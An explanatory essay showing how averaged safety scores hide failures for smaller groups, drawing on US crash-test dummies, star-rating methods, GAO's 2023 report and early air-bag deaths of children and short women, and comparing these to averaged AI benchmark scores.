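# Aggregate safety metrics that hide failures on less common groups: vehicle crash testing and AI evaluation

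## What an average score is and how cars are certified

An aggregate metric is a single number, usually an average, that summarises how well a product performed for everyone or everything in a test. Car star ratings and the accuracy scores of artificial intelligence (AI) systems are examples. The number can be high even when the product fails a small group badly. Suppose a system gets 9,900 of 10,000 cases right, a score of 99%, and one group accounts for 200 of the cases, or 2%. If all 100 errors are in that group, the system gets half of the group's cases wrong.

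A second system that failed 1% of cases in every group would also score 99%, so readers can't distinguish the two systems by this score alone. Distinguishing them requires a disaggregated evaluation, which measures and reports performance separately for each subgroup, a part of the population that shares some trait or circumstance. The lowest subgroup score is the worst-group performance, which is 50% for the first system and 99% for the second. If a subgroup made up only 1% of cases, a system could fail every case in it and still score 99% overall.

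### Two ways for a group to disappear

The 200 cases in the example were at least included in the test, so the tester's records contain the failures. The average hides them, but anyone who has the records and knows which cases belong to the group can find them by calculating the group's score separately.

A group can also be missing from the test population, meaning the people, bodies or cases that the test uses. If the tester had left out the 200 cases, the same system would have scored 100%, so excluding the people it serves worst would have raised its score. A missing group's score can't be calculated from the existing results, so the only remedy is a new test that includes the group.

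Crash testing mostly has the second problem. A laboratory crashes a few cars with a few dummies in them, so it gets no measurements for types of bodies that no dummy represents. AI benchmarks, which are standard collections of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, have both problems. A benchmark may have no items in one language and only a few dozen in another, too few to noticeably change an average over thousands.

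### How a car gets to market in the United States

Certification is a formal statement that a product meets a required standard. For cars sold in the United States, the law requires makers to certify their own vehicles and to use "reasonable care" in doing so. Every new vehicle must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, a set of minimum requirements written by the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The most relevant here is Standard 208, on protecting occupants in frontal crashes. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) states that the agency does not certify vehicles and that the government does not approve them before sale.

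Carmakers can certify a car using computer simulations or engineering analysis instead of crash tests. The standards describe crash tests in detail, but NHTSA (2020) restated its long-held position that those procedures apply to the agency's own compliance tests. According to *Vehicle Safety* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, makers generally do run crash tests, because that is the surest way to know how the car will do if NHTSA tests it.

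NHTSA tests only a sample of cars. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the compliance office's account of its work, the office buys cars from ordinary dealerships, so that it gets what a customer would get, and hires independent laboratories to test them. If a car appears to fail, the maker may inspect it and question the laboratory's staff. If the evidence holds up, the agency presses for a recall, and can then hold a public hearing and issue a formal finding against the maker.

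Standard 208 sets pass marks, the minimum scores a car must reach, but the public doesn't learn by how much a car passed. The New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which NHTSA has run since 1978, provides more detail by rating cars from one to five stars. Cars don't have to earn a minimum number of stars, but makers must print the ratings on the showroom label. According to GAO, rated models made up 86% of the new fleet for model year 2022.

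Carmakers respond to star ratings. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008), the notice that set out the rating method described below, reports that fewer than 30% of the cars tested for model year 1979 would have earned four or five stars for the driver in a frontal crash, compared with 98% for model year 2007. In the same notice, NHTSA rejected a suggestion that carmakers rate their own cars, partly because a carmaker could run several tests and report only the best.

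### From a dummy's sensors to an injury risk

A crash test dummy is a model of a human body. Sensors in its head, neck, chest and thighs record acceleration, force and how far the chest caves in. In a December 2012 research crash in NHTSA's files, a moving barrier struck a car at 90 km/h. The driver dummy's head score was 584 against a limit of 700, its chest compressed by 45 mm against a limit of 63 mm, and its right thigh took about 4,070 newtons against a limit of 10,008. A compliance test compares readings with limits in the same way, and the car fails if any reading is over its limit.

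Star ratings need a further step, because a rating has to express how much danger remains below the limit. Researchers subject cadavers to impacts, note the injuries, and work out which dummy readings correspond to them. The result is an injury risk curve, which turns a reading into a probability. For the head, NHTSA uses

risk = Φ((ln HIC − 7.45231) / 0.73998)

where HIC, the head injury criterion, is the head score, ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The risk in question is that of a serious or worse head injury. A score of 700 gives about 11%. Half that score gives less than 2%, so the danger falls much faster than the reading does.

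The curves also contain averages. The curve for the male dummy's chest calculates risk from chest compression and age, and NHTSA fixed the age at 35 because that was roughly the average among drivers. A car's chest score therefore describes the risk to a 35-year-old driver. At 40 mm of compression, the curve gives a 12% risk of serious chest injury at age 35 and 45% at age 65. Both figures are estimates from a fitted formula, not observed injury rates.

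For the small female dummy in frontal crashes, NHTSA kept the male injury-risk curve for the head and rescaled the male chest curve by the ratio of the two chest depths, 0.817. Neither curve accounts for differences between women and men other than size. By contrast, the curve for the female dummy's pelvis in side crashes allows for weaker bone and assumes an age of 56.

NHTSA then combines the risks for the head, neck, chest and thigh. It treats injuries to these regions as independent events, so the chance of at least one serious injury is one minus the chance of avoiding serious injury in all four. If each region carries a 5% risk, the occupant's combined risk is 18.5%. The average for drivers in the frontal test of model year 2008 cars was 15%, and NHTSA made that the border between three stars and four. A risk below 10% earns five stars, 10 to 15% earns four, 15 to 20% earns three, 20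 to 40% earns two, and anything higher earns one. NHTSA calculated that a car that met the legal limits for a frontal crash with a 20% margin would still carry a 52% risk, so it would be legal to sell but would get one star.

### Whose body is in the seat

Engineers describe a dummy's size by its percentile, which is where it falls in the range of body sizes for its sex. A 50th percentile male is in the middle of the range for men, and a 5th percentile female is smaller than about 95% of women. American crash tests of whole cars use four adult dummies, each of which is one of these two sizes. The details below come from NHTSA's *Interim Report to Congress on Crash Test Dummies* (2022).

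| Dummy | Body it represents | Weight | In US rules since | Place in the star-rating tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid III 50th | Mid-sized man | 77.7 kg | 1986 | Driver, frontal crash |
| Hybrid III 5th | Small woman | 49.1 kg | 2000 | Front passenger, frontal crash |
| ES-2re | Mid-sized man | 72.0 kg | 2006 | Driver, side crash with a barrier |
| SID-IIs | Small woman | 44.5 kg | 2006 | Rear passenger, side crash with a barrier; driver, side crash with a pole |

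The tests for the frontal star rating never use a female dummy as the driver. The tests required by law, under Standard 208, use the small female dummy in both front seats, with and without a seat belt. The common complaint that nobody tests a woman as the driver therefore applies to the frontal rating but not to the legally required tests.

The table includes no dummy of a mid-sized woman and none of a heavy person of either sex. The dummies' dimensions are based on body measurements that are decades old, and Americans have grown heavier since. According to GAO's *Vehicle Crash Tests* (2023), the "mid-sized male" of 1986 is now closer in size to a mid-sized American woman. It still isn't a good stand-in for her, because the sexes differ in more than size and the current dummies leave out some of the physical differences.

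The star rating also hides differences between the groups it tests by averaging their results. NHTSA calculates a car's overall frontal risk as the simple mean of the risks for the two front seats. Since the 2008 decision, the dummies in those seats have represented a mid-sized man and a small woman. If the man's risk is 6% and the woman's is 22%, the mean is 14%, which earns four stars, though the woman's seat alone would get two.

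The choice of weights was a policy decision, and carmakers disagreed about it. General Motors wanted to weight each seat by how often people sit in it, which would have given the driver's seat far more weight. Ford supported the simple mean. NHTSA agreed with Ford, arguing that carmakers would otherwise have little reason to put good equipment in the passenger seats.

Side crash tests of real cars show how an average can hide a poor result. NHTSA had results for six models that laboratories had tested in both a barrier crash and a pole crash. The average risk to the driver dummy was 9% in the barrier crash, which used a male dummy, and 64% in the pole crash, which used a small female dummy. NHTSA weights the barrier crash at 80% and the pole crash at 20%, in line with the share of belted drivers' deaths that each represents, which gives a combined driver risk of 20%. A buyer who saw only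 that figure could not tell that the risk in the pole crash was 64%. Because the crashes differ as well as the dummies, the gap between the two results doesn't measure the effect of sex alone.

NHTSA then averages the driver's side-crash figure with the rear passenger's, and combines the frontal, side and rollover scores into an overall score with weights of 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12. Several organisations warned the agency that a single overall rating could hide poor results. It went ahead because the public wanted one simple number, but agreed to keep publishing the separate score for each seat and each crash. Readers can therefore check the scores behind the average, though they can't look up one for a mid-sized woman.

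### The same steps for an AI system

An AI evaluation has much the same parts as a crash test. The developer or an outside tester assembles a test set, such as recordings for a speech recogniser or medical images for a diagnostic program. A metric turns each output into a mark, such as right or wrong. The score is nearly always an average of these marks, and someone uses it to decide whether to release the system. The test set corresponds to the dummies and the barrier, and the metric corresponds to the risk curve. Either can leave people out. For example, a metric that counts every wrong word equally doesn't account for who needed the word or what for.

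AI mostly lacks a counterpart to Standard 208. Carmakers certify their own cars, but they must follow a public rule that sets the dummy, the crash speed and the injury limits, and a regulator may buy a car and test it. No law sets a test or a passing score for most AI systems, although some jurisdictions have begun to write rules for particular uses. A developer can usually choose the test set and the metric, and decide what counts as good enough and how much of the result to publish. It can also run several tests and report only the best result, as NHTSA feared carmakers would.

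The comparison between cars and AI is imperfect, partly because AI systems and their users change faster than human bodies do. A rib breaks under much the same load this year as last, and NHTSA's specifications for dummies exist so that the same crash gives a similar reading each time, so a dummy from 1986 can still be useful. A developer may replace an AI model within months, sometimes under the same product name, and many models give different answers to the same question on different days. Their users also change, as people find new uses for a system and new kinds of people adopt it. A result for one group can therefore be out of date before anyone has acted on it.

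Body sizes also fall along a scale, so an engineer who knows the crash test results for a 49 kg dummy and a 78 kg dummy can at least roughly guess the result for someone in between. Dialects, disabilities and unusual medical histories don't fall along a scale, so a good score for two of them is poor evidence about a third.

An AI developer's omissions, on the other hand, are harder to excuse on grounds of cost. Every crash test destroys a car, and a new dummy takes years of laboratory work before NHTSA can write it into the rules. Running an AI system on another thousand cases usually costs little. The main expense is finding those cases, which can be slow for a rare group.

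## How the average man became the standard test body

Today's crash test dummies descend from dummies made for military aviation. Gendered Innovations' *Inclusive Crash Test Dummies*, a case study from a Stanford University project on sex and gender in research, dates the first ones to 1949, when engineers developed them for the US Air Force. The armed forces kept women out of major combat roles at the time, so a dummy shaped like a young man represented the equipment's users fairly well. The engineers who adapted the dummies for cars kept the male body, even though it represented car occupants much less well.

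The inventor Samuel Alderson produced the first dummy designed for car crashes in 1968, two years after Congress passed its first major law on vehicle safety. It had the weight distribution of an average man. In 1971, General Motors (GM) combined parts of it with parts of a competitor's dummy to make the Hybrid I, then developed that into the more durable Hybrid II. NHTSA certified the Hybrid II in 1973 as the only approved dummy for testing seat belts and similar equipment, according to Vogel's essay *You Can't Learn A Lot from a Dummy* (2026), in the online edition of the *Iowa Law Review*. The Hybrid II, which represented a mid-sized man, was the first dummy to enter the federal safety standards, under Standard 208.

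GM introduced the Hybrid III in 1976 as the successor to the Hybrid II. It could record 41 channels of data, up from eight. NHTSA has used the mid-sized male version in Standard 208 tests since 1986, at first as an option for carmakers and later as a requirement. That dummy still sits in the driver's seat in the frontal star-rating test.

### A family of four that became three

In 1980 NHTSA hired the University of Michigan to determine the sizes for a new generation of crash dummies. Schneider, Robbins and colleagues (1983), in *Development of Anthropometrically Based Design Specifications for an Advanced Adult Anthropomorphic Dummy*, reported that automotive engineers often discussed using a single dummy of an "average" or "universal" person. They agreed that this would save money but objected that a single dummy can't show how results change with body size. One might be enough for a group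 as uniform as thoroughbred jockeys, but American adults ranged from about 47 kg and 151 cm for a small woman to 102 kg and 187 cm for a large man. They argued that good design practice meant covering at least 90% of users, and that estimating results for sizes between those tested takes at least two dummies.

So by 1983 NHTSA's own contractors had rejected the idea that one mid-sized body was enough.

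The Michigan team also had to choose whose measurements to use. It considered an international set of dummies, but most of the published data from other countries covered soldiers, pilots and other narrow groups. It settled on a US health survey of 1971 to 1974, which had recorded the height and weight of 13,645 people aged 18 to 74. Because NHTSA wanted the dummies for the 1990s, the team tried to work out whether Americans were still getting bigger. The surveys it compared gave conflicting results, and many experts thought the growth was nearly over. The team's analysis dealt mainly with height, and Americans have since become considerably heavier.

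The study's selection criteria covered four dummies, and the team took casts of a mid-sized woman in the seats of four cars. But it built full-size body shells for only three dummies: a small woman, a mid-sized man and a large man. The fourth was evidently the mid-sized woman, so the American programme included an average woman in the early 1980s but dropped her before anyone built a dummy.

The next round of funding also left out the average woman. In 1987 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, gave Ohio State University a contract to develop the Hybrid III in other sizes. The money at first covered only a small female and a large male, according to *Description and Performance of the Hybrid III* (Saul, Pritz and colleagues, 1998), a paper from NHTSA and its test centre on the child and small female versions. The CDC added funds for child dummies in 1989.

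To check whether a dummy behaves like a person, engineers strike its head, neck and chest and compare each response with a "corridor", a band representing a typical human body's response to the same blow. The designers didn't have enough human data to draw corridors for the small female and child dummies, so they rescaled the mid-sized male's corridors for a smaller mass and dimensions. A small female dummy could therefore pass its checks by responding as a scaled-down man would.

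This dummy's weight and key dimensions came from measurements of women, so it is slightly unfair to call it a scaled-down man, as people often do. However, NHTSA itself described it to GAO in nearly the same way. The dummy does not reflect several features typical of women, such as wider hips, a lower centre of gravity and less muscle.

The Michigan measurements later spread beyond the United States. An international project that set out in the late 1990s to design one side-impact dummy for the whole world also began with a mid-sized man. *Anthropometry for WorldSID* (2000) compares body measurements from different regions and selects the Michigan data as the basis for the dummy.

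### Which body sits in which seat

NHTSA has added other bodies to its rules gradually. NHTSA lists a newborn in 1993, then a small woman and children aged one, three and six in 2000, when the agency was rewriting its air bag rules. It added a heavier six-year-old in 2004, a small woman for side crashes in 2006, a ten-year-old in 2012 and a three-year-old for side crashes in 2020. (Gendered Innovations is mistaken in stating that nobody has made a small dummy for side crashes.)

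The child dummies don't ride in American crash tests of whole cars. Laboratories mostly strap them into child seats on a sled, a platform that reproduces the forces of a crash, or place them close to an air bag in a stationary car. The results show how well the child seat works and whether the air bag is dangerous, but not how well the car protects a child in a crash.

The table shows where the adult dummies sit, according to NHTSA's 2022 account. Standard 214 is the federal rule on side crashes. In an offset crash, only part of the car's front hits the barrier.

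| Test | Front seats | Rear seat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard 208, full-width frontal, with belts, 56 km/h | Two mid-sized men; in another test, two small women | Empty |
| Standard 208, full-width frontal, without belts, 32–40 km/h | Two mid-sized men; in another test, two small women | Empty |
| Standard 208, offset frontal, with belts, 40 km/h | Two small women | Empty |
| Standard 214, side barrier, 53 km/h | Mid-sized man on the struck side | Small woman on the struck side |
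| Standard 214, side pole, up to 32 km/h | Mid-sized man on the struck side; in another test, a small woman | Empty |
| Star rating, frontal, 56 km/h | Mid-sized man driving, small woman as passenger | Empty |
| Star rating, side barrier, 62 km/h | Mid-sized man driving | Small woman behind the driver |
| Star rating, side pole, 32 km/h | Small woman driving | Empty |

Vogel counts only one test with a female dummy in the driver's seat, which is correct for the star ratings but leaves out the legally required tests. No test in either group uses a dummy that represents an average woman.

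European tests use much the same dummies. Gendered Innovations, citing the United Nations regulation on frontal collisions, reports that the small female dummy typically sits in the front passenger seat there too, and that no law yet requires a dummy of an average woman. Euro NCAP, the European consumer rating programme, goes further than the American one for children, because it puts child dummies in the back seats of the cars it crashes. In 2020 it also adopted a mid-sized male version of THOR, a newer frontal dummy with more sensors and more lifelike movement.

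### People outside the car

Pedestrians were the last group added to the American ratings. On September 18, 2026, 48 years after the programme began, NHTSA published its first results on how well cars protect the pedestrians they hit, in *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results for 2027 Vehicle Models*. The tests use separate model body parts instead of a whole dummy. Laboratories fire child-sized and adult-sized heads at the hood and windshield, an upper leg at the front edge of the hood, and a full lower limb at the bumper.

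The agency announced that 102 models from 10 carmakers had met the criteria, but did not say how many had failed. A car's page on the ratings website shows that the car passed, that it failed, that results are pending, or that the carmaker has not submitted any. Like an average, a single verdict covering both child and adult heads doesn't show a buyer whether a car that passed did equally well for both.

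### Why the mid-sized man came first

NHTSA and the engineers gave several reasons for their choices over the years, and some hold up better than others.

One reason the average man became the standard test body was a lack of data on anyone else. GAO found that most of the cadavers in injury research had resembled the mid-sized male dummy. The shortage partly sustained itself, because having a male dummy gave researchers a reason to study male bodies, and the resulting data made another male dummy the easiest to design next. The gap is harder to close for children because researchers generally regard tests on children's bodies as taboo, so designers scaled the child dummies down from adults.

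NHTSA officials also told GAO that they had developed the male THOR before the female one because men made up most of the deaths and because the sensors were hard to fit into a smaller body. Men do make up most of the deaths; crashes killed 30,831 men and 11,787 women in 2022, according to Vogel. But these totals depend heavily on how people drive. NHTSA itself describes men's greater risk-taking as a major confounding factor, meaning a difference between the groups that distorts the comparison. A count of deaths is a reason to care about men's safety, but it doesn't show whether a man or a woman is more likely to be injured in a given crash. Women are also more likely to drive now than when NHTSA designed its frontal rating test.

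Cost explains where the dummies sit in the crash tests behind the star ratings. NHTSA officials told GAO that a dummy of a mid-sized man in the driver's seat would represent average adults of both sexes, while a dummy of a small woman in the front passenger seat would represent small adults and older children. This arrangement covered a wide range of people in a single crash. Testing the dummies in swapped seats as well would have required a second crash.

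A dummy, unlike a person, also has to survive repeated crashes and give similar readings each time. Different copies of the same dummy have to agree, or a carmaker could blame a failed test on the dummy. Saul and colleagues therefore accepted responses that didn't fit the human corridors perfectly. NHTSA also needs detailed drawings, performance requirements and evidence of durability before it writes a dummy into its rules. These requirements help explain why each new dummy takes so long, but they don't explain why the mid-sized man went first every time.

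The last reason was the belief that testing with a mid-sized dummy, perhaps along with a small one, protects nearly everyone. Some of the people GAO interviewed said the two sizes work best for people roughly between them. The average American woman is between them by weight, at 161 pounds (73 kg), only 10 pounds less than the mid-sized male dummy.

The average woman is about 163 cm tall, 11 cm shorter than the male dummy and 13 cm taller than the small female dummy. She may also sit in a different position from either. Laboratories put the male dummy's seat at the middle of its track and the small female dummy's seat as far forward as it goes, but GAO cites research showing that most people, whatever their size, sit in neither position. Two researchers told GAO that varying the seat position by even a few inches would lead to safety features that protect more people. The average woman is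 within the range of tested sizes, but no test measures what happens to someone with her combination of height, weight and seat position.

### GAO's 2023 report

In a 2021 law, Congress told GAO to examine whether the dummies served everyone. GAO staff reviewed 28 publications and conducted 26 interviews with researchers, carmakers, safety groups and others. The interviews were not a representative sample, and when GAO attributes a view to "several" stakeholders, the view came up in only three to five interviews.

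GAO found that women face a higher risk of death and of some injuries than men in similar crashes. One of the clearest differences is that women injure their lower legs more often, but GAO found that the current dummies have no sensors there, so a car can't fail a test because of those injuries. In 2002, NHTSA asked for comments on dummies with instrumented lower legs and wrote that there was considerable merit in using them, but it never finished the rule. Officials told GAO that they had instead pursued THOR, which has such sensors.

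For older people, the main concern was the chest. The current frontal dummies measure chest compression with a single sensor, and carmakers can choose where the belt lies on the dummy in their own tests. If they place it farther from the sensor, the reading may understate the force on a real chest, giving carmakers less reason to install belts that spread the load better. The star ratings also include no frontal test at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h) or less, although many frontal crashes happen at those speeds and older people are more likely than others to be injured in them.

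GAO was less certain about the risks to heavier people. These are higher in some respects, but researchers don't fully understand why, partly because the effect of weight depends on where a person carries it. More than 40% of American adults are obese, and no dummy in NHTSA's tests represents them. The 1987 contract produced a large male dummy weighing 223 pounds (101 kg), but it is tall rather than obese and was scaled up from the mid-sized man, so it wouldn't show how a seat belt fits over a large abdomen. In 2008, NHTSA declined to add this dummy to the star ratings, saying it needed more research.

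None of NHTSA's frontal crash tests puts a dummy in the back seat, even though frontal crashes made up almost 60% of all crashes in 2020. Back-seat passengers are often children or older adults. Industry stakeholders told GAO that back-seat safety had fallen behind as a result, and safety groups said that back seats were less likely to have advanced belts. For most adults, the back may no longer be the safest place in the car. NHTSA responded that back seats are hard to design because they have to suit everyone from infants to the elderly.

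In 2013 NHTSA asked for comments on two possible remedies, a "silver car" rating for older buyers and a "family star rating" based on child dummies in the back seat. It had adopted neither by 2023, and GAO criticised it for not explaining why. A five-year plan on older people's safety expired in 2018, and NHTSA didn't replace it.

GAO also credited NHTSA for a new dummy that had worked. NHTSA had noticed in crash records that people 5 feet 4 inches (163 cm) or shorter suffered a disproportionate share of serious and fatal injuries in side crashes. It chose a small female dummy to represent them and in 2009 began requiring a pole test with that dummy in the driver's seat, partly to encourage side air bags that would protect shorter people.

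The report's one recommendation was that NHTSA develop and publish a plan, with milestones, for addressing the dummies' limitations. NHTSA agreed and issued a plan in 2024. GAO now lists the recommendation as closed and implemented, which means only that a plan exists. The recommendation didn't call for any particular dummy or test, and GAO acknowledged in 2023 that a plan might not speed up the changes.

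### From missing bodies to harm

Regulatory records are very good evidence of who was left out of crash tests. The rules specify each dummy's size and the tests that use it, so researchers can establish that the average woman was absent without relying on memory or a carmaker's word.

The choice of dummies for official tests is poor evidence of how much harm followed. All six carmakers that GAO interviewed said they voluntarily used additional dummies when developing cars, although those that used a large male dummy took no injury measurements from it. Equipment designed around one body can also protect others. NHTSA estimates that seat belts saved almost 375,000 lives between 1975 and 2017, including those of people who were not mid-sized men. The difference in death risk between women and men has also narrowed in newer cars, although NHTSA never added an average female dummy to its tests.

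Including a group in the test doesn't guarantee its protection either. Investigators have to look at the people who were hurt to find out what harm the choice of test bodies caused. They did so in the 1990s, when air bags began to kill children and small women.

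## Deaths caused by early air bags

Air bags saved an estimated 1,136 lives in the United States between 1986 and 1995, according to *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags* (Kahane, 1996), a statistical study for NHTSA. By the end of 1995, the agency had also identified 30 people whom air bags had killed in crashes they should have survived. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) reports that ten years later the toll had reached 264, including 166 infants and children. The early bags greatly benefited most adults but raised the risk of death for children up to about ten in the front seat, and the total number of lives saved did not show this increased risk.

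### Why the bags were so forceful

The 1984 version of Standard 208 required cars to protect people in the front seats even if they didn't buckle up. Only 14% of drivers wore seat belts in 1983, so the standard included a crash test with unbelted dummies. The two dummies, both modeled on mid-sized men, had to stay within the injury limits when the car hit a rigid barrier at 30 mph (48 km/h).

In such a crash the bumper stops at once, but for about the first 50 milliseconds the people inside stay in their seats and the cabin keeps moving at nearly 30 mph. Over the next 50 to 75 milliseconds the cabin stops, while anyone unbelted keeps moving forward at close to the original speed. The bag has to be full before they reach it. In less than 50 milliseconds, sensors detect the crash, a chemical charge produces nitrogen gas, and the bag bursts through a cover in the steering wheel or instrument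 panel and fills. It then cushions the body, releasing gas through vents as the body presses into it.

A full air bag needs high pressure to hold a large unbelted man off the steering wheel, and the pressure at the start of inflation has to be much higher. Small cars may have made the problem worse, because they stop more abruptly in a barrier test and leave the bag less time to fill.

Early air bags were dangerous in the first two or three inches (5 to 8 cm) of their path. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), which rewrote the air bag rules, describes two ways a bag can injure someone that close. The cover can strike the person as the bag breaks out, or the unfolding bag can mould itself around the person and then snap into its full shape.

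People got that close in ordinary ways. Hard braking pulls a person forward with a force of up to their own weight, so an unbelted child, whose feet don't reach the floor, slides toward the instrument panel. A rear-facing infant seat keeps the baby's head near the panel for the whole trip. Some drivers under five feet (152 cm) sat within 10 inches (25 cm) of the wheel to reach the pedals. An adult of any size might lean forward to adjust the radio.

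Standard 208 set the test results that dummies had to meet but left the air bag's design to carmakers, so it didn't force them to build one that was dangerous to children. In 1981, a NHTSA contractor reported building and testing inflators with two levels of power, intended to spare children who were out of position. Regulators listed similar ideas in 1984 but required none of them, and carmakers mostly didn't adopt them until the late 1990s. A car could pass with a bag that fired at full force in every crash, because no required test put a dummy close to the bag.

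The hazard was known by the early 1970s, when researchers simulated air bag injuries to badly positioned children. But analyses in the 1970s and 1980s suggested that the benefits would far exceed the harm for almost every group except infants. In 1991, before an air bag had killed any infant, NHTSA warned parents never to put a rear-facing seat in front of one. As late as May 1995, an agency press release described air bags as excellent extra protection for most children.

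### A good average

To measure the effect of air bags, Kahane had to estimate in 1996 how many people would have died without them. One method compared deaths of drivers and front-seat passengers in the millions of cars that had an air bag only for the driver. The other compared deaths in frontal crashes, where air bags are designed to fire, with deaths in other crashes. Averaging the two methods gave an estimate of 11% fewer driver deaths, with an uncertainty range of 7 to 15%. The reduction was about the same for passengers aged 13 or over.

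The study also found that the risk fell by 13.5% for male drivers and 9.5% for female drivers, a difference that could easily be chance. For drivers aged 70 or over it fell by only 1.5%, with a margin of error that ran from a 12% increase to a 15% decrease. Kahane noted that a net effect near zero doesn't show that the bags had no effect on older drivers, because they could have been killing some and saving an equal number of others.

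Children fared much worse. In cars with driver and passenger air bags, 38 front-seat passengers aged 12 or under and 30 of their drivers had died. In cars with only a driver's bag, 74 children and 110 drivers had died. The ratio of child to driver deaths was 88% higher with a passenger bag (1.27) than without one (0.67).

Kahane's figures also show how the average changes as older passengers are included. For passengers up to age 10, the risk was 131% higher with a passenger bag. For those up to 14 it was 17% higher, and for those up to 15 it was 3% lower. For passengers of all ages it was 12% lower. Adults and teenagers so outnumbered children that their good results, in Kahane's words, "statistically eclipse" the children's bad ones.

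Counts of lives gave the same impression. Through 1995, passenger bags had saved an estimated 88 people aged 13 or over and killed 14 children. NHTSA's *The Safety Problem*, an appendix with counts up to November 15, 1996, projected what would happen if every car and light truck had the air bags of the time and nobody changed their habits. Passenger bags would save 714 people aged 13 or over each year and kill 128 children, a net saving of 586 lives. That is reasonable evidence that passenger air bags were better than none. It doesn't settle whether the design was acceptable, because the people saved and the people killed belonged to different groups, and a gentler bag might have spared the children and still saved the older passengers.

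By 2006 Kahane had far more data. The table covers front seats with first-generation air bags in model year 1989 to 1997 vehicles that crashed between 1990 and 2003. A death counts as caused by the bag if investigators traced the fatal injury to it and estimated that the vehicle's speed had changed by less than 25 mph (40 km/h), a change NHTSA treated as survivable. The last row is the sum of the others.

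| People in the front seats | Deaths caused by the bag | All deaths in frontal crashes | Bag-caused deaths as a percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passengers aged 12 or under | 146 | 351 | 41.6% |
| Passengers aged 13 or over | 9 | 3,899 | 0.23% |
| Drivers | 78 | 29,361 | 0.27% |
| Everyone | 233 | 33,611 | 0.69% |

Children account for about 1% of the frontal-crash deaths in the table but 63% of the deaths that air bags caused. An analyst who saw only the bottom row would conclude that air bags caused almost none of the deaths in frontal crashes.

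The rows aren't perfectly comparable. NHTSA reviewed every child passenger's death in its national database of fatal crashes and sent investigators whenever the crash speed looked low. It didn't do this for adult deaths, so it probably missed some that air bags caused. But that can't explain the gap, since even ten times as many adult cases would still be less than 3% of adult deaths. The percentages are also slightly inexact, because a few of the investigated crashes happened in places the database leaves out, such as parking lots.

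The children's row is also an average, so the next table divides it by age. The last column compares children's risk of dying in a frontal crash when the car had an early passenger air bag to their risk when it had no passenger air bag.

| Age | Bag-caused deaths as a percentage of frontal deaths | Change in risk with an early bag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 | 64% | +208% |
| 1–5 | 51% | +129% |
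| 6–10 | 32% | +37% |
| 11–12 | 6% | −51% |
| All children | 42% | +47% |

Early air bags more than tripled the risk of death for infants but halved it for 11- and 12-year-olds. The overall increase for ages 6 to 10 could be due to chance, but it combines a near doubling of risk for unbelted children with almost no change for belted ones.

### Finding the deaths one at a time

NHTSA found the problem through its Special Crash Investigations program, whose staff examine individual crashes. They study medical records and the inside of the vehicle, and estimate how much speed the vehicle lost. They confirmed the first death from a frontal air bag in 1991 and the first such death of a child in 1993, according to *Special Crash Investigations*, a retrospective NHTSA published in January 2010.

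NHTSA counted one child killed by an air bag in 1993, five in 1994, eight in 1995 and 17 by mid-November 1996. The number of vehicles with passenger air bags rose from 1.4 million in model year 1993 to 10.8 million in model year 1996. The agency began a public campaign on October 27, 1995, extending its warnings from infants to older children.

The statistics could not have settled the matter at that point. In Kahane's study, published the following August, the 88% increase in child deaths was statistically significant but was based on a small comparison group. Kahane preferred a larger group, cars with no air bags, and reduced its driver deaths by 11% to approximate the effect of a driver's air bag. That method gave an increase of 28%, which could easily have been due to chance. Kahane wrote that the statistics alone would not ordinarily have supported a definite conclusion, but that the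 investigations had already established that air bags were harming children. The 2006 evaluation gives a simpler account, in which the early statistics had shown a significant increase for children up to about age 10.

Investigators could act sooner than statisticians because they didn't need a comparison group. A single death in a slow crash, with injuries consistent with a blow from the air bag, is evidence that the air bag killed that person. Statisticians would have had to collect enough deaths with and without air bags to rule out chance, and more children would have died in the meantime.

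Only the individual investigations could reveal the driver deaths caused by air bags. There were so few that preventing all of them would not visibly change the overall death rate, as Kahane pointed out in 2006. Waiting for more data would therefore not have helped. The same was true of the most vulnerable drivers in the records, unbelted women aged 70 or over and no taller than 5 feet 3 inches (160 cm). Air bags had caused seven of their 180 deaths, or 3.9%, which is 14 times the share for all drivers but lower than the share for children of 11 and 12.

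Investigations have weaknesses too. Investigators can count the people a device kills but not those it saves, so it took statistics to show that air bags left young children worse off on balance. The findings also depend on which crashes the investigators choose to examine.

In October 1996, the Los Angeles Times' *Air Bags Put Women At Risk, Data Show* reported from NHTSA's own data that 15 of the 18 drivers killed by air bags since 1990 were women between 4 feet 8 inches and 5 feet 5 inches tall (142 to 165 cm). At least three of them had been wearing seat belts. The agency had issued many warnings about children, but according to the newspaper it had not drawn attention to the risk to smaller women. The October 1995 warning had mentioned adults, but only those not wearing seat belts. NHTSA's top officials declined to comment to the newspaper.

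### What the victims had in common

By April 2000, investigators had confirmed 158 deaths caused by air bags: 92 children, 60 drivers and six adult passengers. All the victims had been very close to the air bag when it started to inflate, and NHTSA concluded that this was the common factor, rather than height, weight, sex or age. Eighteen of the children were infants in rear-facing seats. Almost all of the other 74 were unbelted or wearing their belts incorrectly, and most had moved forward when the driver braked. Of the 60 drivers, only 18 are known to have worn their belts properly.

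Kahane's counts for drivers mostly fit this conclusion. The bag caused 0.9% of frontal deaths among drivers up to 5 feet 3 inches tall, and none of the 3,442 deaths among those over six feet (183 cm). Adding up the same counts by sex gives 57 of 9,274 deaths for women and 19 of 19,133 for men, so the share caused by the bag was about six times as high for women. But the bag caused none of the 2,135 deaths among women 5 feet 7 inches (170 cm) or taller.

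Height may not explain the whole difference. Among drivers 5 feet 4 to 5 feet 6 inches tall (163 to 168 cm), the rate for women was still twice that for men, and investigators found no cases among the shortest men. But few men are that short, and Kahane judged it unclear whether being female added any risk beyond being shorter on average.

A breakdown by sex would have revealed a problem that the total hid, but sex was a poor guide to who was at risk. The danger came from being too close to the air bag, so a man slumped over the wheel was in far more danger than a tall woman, who was in little. Analysts couldn't have relied on height either, because the national database didn't record drivers' heights until 1998. Knowing the cause also allowed NHTSA to give drivers advice they could follow, which was to wear a belt and keep at least 10 inches between the breastbone and the centre of the air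 bag cover.

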